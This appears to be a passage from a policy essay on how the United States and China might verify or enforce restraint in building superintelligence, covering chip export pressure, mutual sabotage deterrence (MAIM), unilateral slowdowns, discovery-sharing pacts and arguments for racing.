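In addition to relying on exports, Plan A would concentrate computing power in particular countries outside the deal, with military forces watching, according to *5 Plan A scenarios*, which questions whether this is plausible. The great powers might then learn a great deal about the data centres of a country outside the deal, while that country learned little about what they were doing. A related complaint in The Brussels Times is that Europe and the rest of the world have had no part in the talks so far.

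Smaller countries have a reason to accept an unequal system if they would suffer from a catastrophe as much as anyone else. They would accept it more readily if they received the inspectors' reports on the United States and China directly, which would also make it harder for the two powers to cover up each other's violations.

### Threatening to hold China back

The United States and China would first have to want an agreement. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to obtain a deal that binds both countries. Throttling would mean slowing China's progress if it refused, most obviously through American control over chips.

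Invented numbers show how such a threat could work. Suppose Beijing values an unrestricted race at 4, an equal agreement at 3, a race in which the United States holds it back at 2, and permanent second place at 1. Without the threat, Beijing prefers to race. The threat lowers the value of racing to 2, so Beijing prefers the equal agreement but still refuses second place. If it valued second place at 2.5, the same threat could force it into an unequal deal, and Beijing might suspect that this was Washington's real aim.

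The United States can put pressure on China. On 16 November it introduced a rule that requires a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that rent Chinese companies computing power equivalent to more than about 760 H100s. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips provide about a fifth of all China's computing power, and a third of what it can use to train its most advanced models. It also estimates that enforcing the rule would add six months to the American lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind now, so the lead might almost double.

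Beijing may not believe that Washington would keep up the pressure. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* doubts whether the Commerce Department will enforce the rule, and China's retaliation in the trade war showed that it can apply pressure too.

A threat also has to come with a promise to stop if the other side complies, because China gains nothing by agreeing to restraint if the United States holds it back either way. Suppliers already serving Chinese customers have ninety days to obtain licences, so Washington could still offer to grant them generously as part of a bargain. Doing so would be hard to defend at home after a scandal over smuggled Nvidia chips, and GZERO Media expects Congress to add further controls.

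Carrying out the threat could make an agreement harder to verify. Chinese companies that can't rent chips openly have more reason to smuggle them, and smuggled chips are the hardest for inspectors to find. It might also make Beijing less willing to stop. In the model by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, a country that has fallen far behind must fear catastrophe more before it will pause alongside the leader. The threat seems most promising if Beijing would otherwise race to win, but if it is racing only out of fear, pressure might convince it that the fear was justified.

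In one scenario in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an American company builds AI that can do almost all remote work, and China threatens war unless the United States slows down. The two governments then make a mostly one-sided agreement in which China checks American data centres, because China has few chips of its own. China might also receive older AI models or a share of the economic gains. It would learn far more about American AI work than the United States would learn about Chinese work. Unless the gains were large, the deal might still leave China permanently in second place, which Salib expects it to refuse.

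### Who would sign

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. After the September summit, the Brussels Times similarly argued that China has little reason to accept a ceiling while it is narrowing the gap in AI and adding electricity generation much faster than the United States.

American leaders may hesitate for the opposite reason. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports that when asked how large a lead over China would make them willing to slow down, nobody in Washington had a clear answer. Qian concludes that the problem is partly psychological, because people who fear losing keep finding new evidence that China is about to win. If Qian is right, better inspections of Chinese chips would not be enough to reassure them, because some of the fear concerns factories, power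 stations and talent that no AI agreement would cover.

Even a president willing to make a deal would have limited power to carry it out. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* points out that private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls spending, courts hear property disputes, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement suspects that a government alarmed enough to make the deal would take over the companies. A takeover would make promises easier to keep, but would also put the most advanced AI in the hands of a government that might be tempted to use it.

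A president could avoid the Senate by making an informal agreement, but the next president could abandon it just as easily. Trump's term ends in January 2029, the year in which Plan A has the two countries make their deal. Even if inspectors could tell Beijing what American data centres are doing this month, it wouldn't know who will win the next election. A Chinese government deciding whether to give up years of work may therefore care as much about how hard the agreement is to leave as about how well it is verified.

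## Holding back without full assurance

Governments might hold back from building superintelligence even if no inspection could show that their rivals were doing the same. A government might expect sabotage if it tried to build it, have a long enough lead to slow down alone, or receive something valuable for staying out of the race. In each case it still has to know something about its rivals, but not that all of them have stopped. Some writers reject restraint and think a faster race would be safer.

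### Mutual sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states deter one another with threats of sabotage, an arrangement called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Any state that made a bid for AI dominance could expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeded. The rivals would begin with covert sabotage and, if that failed, could move on to open cyberattacks, then strikes on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

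The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which either side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. As Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, MAIM relies on rivals attacking a project while it is still under way rather than taking revenge afterwards, and the threat could work even if the victim never learned who had attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja think such attacks are feasible today because the largest data centres are hard to put underground, most AI companies have weak security, and powerful states could interrupt the supply of chips.

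Under MAIM, a state has to be confident that it would notice a rival's dangerous project and could stop it in time, but it doesn't have to know that the rival has no project. The rival also has to know that the state could do this, or the threat won't deter it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore write that each side's readiness to maim "must be common knowledge". So MAIM requires common knowledge that a dangerous project would be noticed and could be stopped in time, rather than the third premise's common knowledge that nobody is building superintelligence.

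That is still a demanding condition. Suppose that success is worth 10 to a state, that losing its project to sabotage costs it 1, and that not trying is worth 0. If rivals have a 90 per cent chance of noticing the project in time, and their sabotage then works 90 per cent of the time, they stop it 81 per cent of the time. The attempt is still worth

0.19 × 10 − 0.81 × 1 ≈ 1.1,

so the state goes ahead. Rivals would have to stop more than ten attempts in eleven to deter it.

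In this example, a state loses little by trying and failing, for a reason that Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND have given. The state loses its project whether it halts the work itself or rivals destroy it, so it may as well try to finish it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of destruction would be useful even against such a state. The state would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would leave less for research. If it also refused to negotiate, other governments would know what it intended.

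### Red lines that outsiders can see

A threat of sabotage deters only if both sides know what would trigger it. Hendrycks has suggested a red line at fully automated AI research, when thousands of AI systems design their successors without human help. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this is about the latest point at which anyone could react. Companies also approach this line gradually, so no single step would clearly justify an attack. A model that programs better is usually better at AI research, whether or not its developers wanted that. Even developers can't predict how good a model will be, and a foreign government would have to judge it from outside.

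Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. A state could instead threaten something it can already see, such as a rival's other industries, but this would be closer to blackmail than to deterrence.

MIRI also doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a project. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In exercises where players represented the United States and China, covert sabotage slowed both sides' AI projects but stopped neither. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in data centres. Outsiders can see these activities, but forbidding them would delay some of AI's benefits. The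 result would resemble MIRI's own draft agreement, with threats partly replacing inspectors.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that automated research would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They add that an imprecise red line can still deter. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that limit by taking down the power grid. But a government might not notice that a rival had begun automated research in a data centre, whereas everyone would notice a national blackout.

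Poor visibility could lead states to attack harmless projects as well as miss dangerous ones. In an example from AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service, and Washington mistakes this for a race to superintelligence. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival is racing to build superintelligence, and that intelligence agencies raise the alarm 80 per cent of the time if it is and 10 per cent of the time if it isn't. Only 47 per cent of alarms would then be correct, so a government that attacked after every alarm would hit harmless projects more often than dangerous ones.

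Fear of such an attack could start a conflict. If each government expects the other to strike on suspicion, each has a reason to strike first. Spying would also create tension, since agents who can measure a rival's progress can often steal its methods. So MAIM would give a state that wasn't building superintelligence more reason to prove it.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility is dangerous, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They think MAIM could begin with what states can do alone and add inspections later, so deterrence would help states obtain verification rather than replace it. Governments are unlikely to accept inspections until they have a strong reason to.

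It is also unclear how long the early stage could last. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether sabotage would be effective enough to deter anyone. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better surveillance and security might make covert sabotage impossible. States could then threaten only missile strikes, and in a dispute over a data centre they would have to choose between doing nothing and risking war.

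### A leader that slows down alone

The United States could slow down without any threat or agreement if its lead were long enough. The ChinaTalk analysis estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies couldn't follow American ones so closely. It calls following closely "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. Chinese companies distil American models, buy training data once it gets cheaper, and pick up methods from publications, conversations and spies.

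The longer estimate starts from computing power. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much as their Chinese competitors, and the Institute for Progress calculated from past trends that this should give them a lead of about 13 months. It then estimated that distillation cuts that lead by about half. Saif Khan similarly estimates in Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* that the gap could almost double without distillation. Khan co-wrote the Institute for Progress's policy recommendations, so his estimate may not be independent.

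If drafting is this important, American companies that slowed down would leave Chinese ones with less to copy. The ChinaTalk analysis considers a rule that makes companies hold back new models for six more months of safety tests. Chinese companies would then wait six months longer to learn from each model, so the gap might hardly change. But this rule wouldn't slow the approach to superintelligence, because the companies would keep building better models in private.

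A limit on computing power would slow it, at the cost of part of the lead. The analysis argues that the cost would be smaller than people expect, because each further step in ability takes a multiple of the computing power that the last one took. If the lead grows with the logarithm of the American advantage, r, it would be

13 × log r / log 16 months

before drafting. The table applies this formula to deeper and deeper cuts, with two assumptions about how much drafting wins back.

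| Computing power American companies keep | Lead without drafting | Lead if drafting halves it | Lead if drafting wins back 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 9.8 months | 4.9 months | 3.3 months |
| A quarter | 6.5 months | 3.3 months | None |
| A tenth | 2.2 months | 1.1 months | None |

The United States could give up half its computing power and stay ahead under either assumption. Whether it could give up more and still lead depends on how drafting works, which nobody has measured well.

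The lead might also change at a different rate once the leader slowed down. Anthropic reports early evidence that its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the defences last, the American lead should grow, but slowing down would then do less to hold China back, because Chinese companies would already be learning less from American models.

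Chinese companies might also do more original work if they had less to copy. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned its AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models. A Chinese news outlet reported that he did so partly because copying could help ByteDance catch up with its competitors but would make it hard to overtake them. But original research needs chips for experiments, and China is short of them. Qian makes the same point about electricity, which China has plenty of but can't turn into computing power without advanced chips.

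Even on favourable assumptions, slowing alone would gain only limited time. Amodei's condition that China must not overtake the United States limits any slowdown to the length of the American lead. Drafting would extend this limit, since China would slow down too. But if American progress stopped, Chinese companies could copy whatever American advances they hadn't yet copied and then continue with their own chips. A slowdown might allow another year of safety work, but it could not replace the halt of several decades that MIRI wants to make possible.

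Not everyone thinks the United States has time to spare. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, put its lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. His estimate is close to ChinaTalk's, so the two disagree less about the length of the lead than about what the United States can do with it.

Washington could act on ChinaTalk's argument without knowing whether Beijing wanted restraint, but it would need to know how far behind China was. Most estimates of this gap come from tests of released models. The analysis adds about two months to the American lead because American companies often keep their best models private for months, and it assumes that Chinese companies release theirs quickly. A secret Chinese project would release nothing, so the published estimates could do little to reassure a government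 that feared one.

### Rules for American companies

The AI Futures Project, which wrote Plan A, has also suggested how the United States could slow its own companies. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, describe four options:

- Companies temporarily stop improving their models. The government could enforce this by requiring them to use all their computing power to serve customers.
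- Companies use at least a set share of their computing power to serve customers, perhaps 70 per cent, and another share for safety research, perhaps 25 per cent. They publish nearly all the code and results of the safety research.
- Companies use AI for AI research only if the model finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
- Companies keep the risk of an existential catastrophe below a limit, such as 1 per cent a month, and outside assessors check that they do.

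Lifland and colleagues would start with the simplest option and move to better but harder ones. They think the government could impose a slowdown today with almost no preparation, though they worked out the proposals in less than a week and present them as tentative.

Such rules could quickly use up a lead, judging by their example figures. The second option leaves 5 per cent of a company's computing power for everything else. If companies now use half their computing power to develop models, they would keep only a tenth of that amount, which is the bottom row of the table. Under the third option, American researchers would work with AI models about as good as the best Chinese ones. Under the last option, a company could keep the risk of catastrophe just under 1 per cent a month and still run an 11 per cent risk each year.

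Lifland and colleagues want the government to measure AI abilities regularly so that it can adjust all these numbers. They also hope to replace domestic rules with international ones as early as possible. The domestic rules could help with this, because published research and outside auditors would give Beijing some evidence of what American companies were doing. Beijing would still have to trust American auditors, and it would learn nothing about secret military work.

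Beijing might see a slowdown combined with stronger measures against copying as another attempt to keep China behind, rather than as restraint. According to the Trivium China Podcast, China has begun to argue that banning distillation is an unfair trading practice.

### Trading discoveries for restraint

The leader could also share some of what it learns and ask for restraint in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) models such a pact between a leader and a laggard.

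Both states build up knowledge one discovery at a time. In each period, a state that does research has some chance of making a discovery and some chance of causing an accident that harms both. Each discovery brings ordinary benefits. It may also turn out to be the last step to transformative AI, which ends the race, rewards the winner in every later period and harms the loser. The pact works like this:

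1. The laggard stops its research.
2. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one of its older ones, so the gap stays the same.
3. If the leader withholds a discovery or the laggard resumes research, the pact ends for good and each state pursues its own interest.
4. If the leader reaches transformative AI, it keeps the last discovery to itself.

The laggard gets a steady flow of tested technology without paying for research, and both states suffer fewer accidents. The leader has a reason to keep sharing because the laggard never falls further behind and could always start racing again. Cash payments may not work as well, because the gap would grow until the leader no longer feared a race and could stop paying. A laggard that foresaw this might refuse the deal.

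The pact can fail if the gap is too small or too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, it holds only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the leader is one ahead, the laggard would rather try to overtake. If the leader is three or more ahead, it is likely enough to win anyway that it would rather keep its discoveries. Each discovery has a one in ten chance of being the last, so the two-discovery gap is a fifth of the ten discoveries the leader still has to make on average.

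Higher stakes can make the pact easier to sustain. If losing the race is only a quarter as bad as in that example, the leader won't share, however large or small the gap, because it has too little to fear from a race. No gap works if the ordinary benefits are too high, but if they are low enough, any large gap will sustain the pact, since a laggard with almost no chance of winning will either accept it or drop out of the race even without one.

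Stafford and Trager also examine pacts in which one side can't see whether the other is complying. A laggard that could do research in secret might still choose not to, because research is expensive, an accident would expose the work, and it receives the leader's discoveries anyway. If the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered, the leader can promise to share something at fixed intervals. An unlucky leader with nothing new to share would look like a cheat, and the pact would collapse. Both kinds of pact work only under some conditions, but they show that a state with enough to lose may comply even if nobody can check.

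Their historical case is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the 1960s, several countries were close enough to building a bomb to worry Washington and Moscow, and they objected to a treaty that offered them nothing in return for not building one. The two powers then added promises of access to peaceful nuclear technology. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them. Alliances also helped limit the spread, though, and some studies find that civilian nuclear help makes states more likely to seek weapons.

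A similar pact for AI would end the race but would not prevent superintelligence, because the leader would keep working towards it. China would have to accept permanent second place, which Salib and Goldstein expect it to refuse. The leader would also need to know which discoveries were safe to share. This is harder for AI than for nuclear power, because a better training method helps with almost everything.

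China already gets many of the benefits of such a pact through distillation, without promising anything in return. If American companies managed to stop it, Washington would have something to trade. But stopping it would also lengthen the American lead, and in this model a leader that is too far ahead has no reason to trade.

### Racing to end the uncertainty

Sarah Kreps favours a faster, more open race because she thinks the uncertain period before AGI is the main danger. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, she compares this period with 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union had crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AGI might even make later crises safer, for example by simulating how a rival would interpret a blockade and giving both sides similar forecasts.

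Her historical example partly weakens her argument. The United States had built and used the atomic bomb by August 1945, so all these crises came after the technology arrived. Its arrival did not end the uncertainty, and a faster Soviet programme might only have made the crises happen sooner.

Kreps also assumes that governments could follow one another's progress through published test results, known amounts of computing power and other signs. She accepts that a state could put itself at a disadvantage by being open while its rival stayed secretive. To reduce this risk, she suggests tracking computing power, auditing hardware and measuring energy use, which are also ways to verify a halt. Governments that could monitor each other this closely would find it easier to hold back, as well as to race safely.

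In the same volume, Miles Brundage argues that speed is a danger. Companies sometimes used to hold a finished model for many months before releasing it, but by 2025 outside testing often lasted only days or weeks. Brundage grants that better procedures explain part of the change. He also points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors did, so if one company took a shortcut, the others could follow.

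He expects the same pressure on armed forces. Automated systems on two sides could start a war before any leader understood what was happening, by reacting rapidly to each other as trading programs did in the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. A hotline between leaders might be too slow to help. Kreps expects AGI to make such crises safer, but leaders would have to get through the race first.

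Kreps and Brundage also disagree about how much time is left. Writing in 2025, Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Acceleration could remove many years of uncertainty if Kreps is right, but only months if Brundage is, and developers would need those months for safety work. By August 2026, Fist and colleagues were describing AI as superhuman at many aspects of software development, which fits Brundage's forecast better.

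The volume's editors think the choice between the two views depends partly on whether competition makes openness less likely. Some American companies have already responded to Chinese copying by hiding their models' full reasoning. This makes commercial sense, but it leaves outsiders with less of the information that Kreps's faster race would need.
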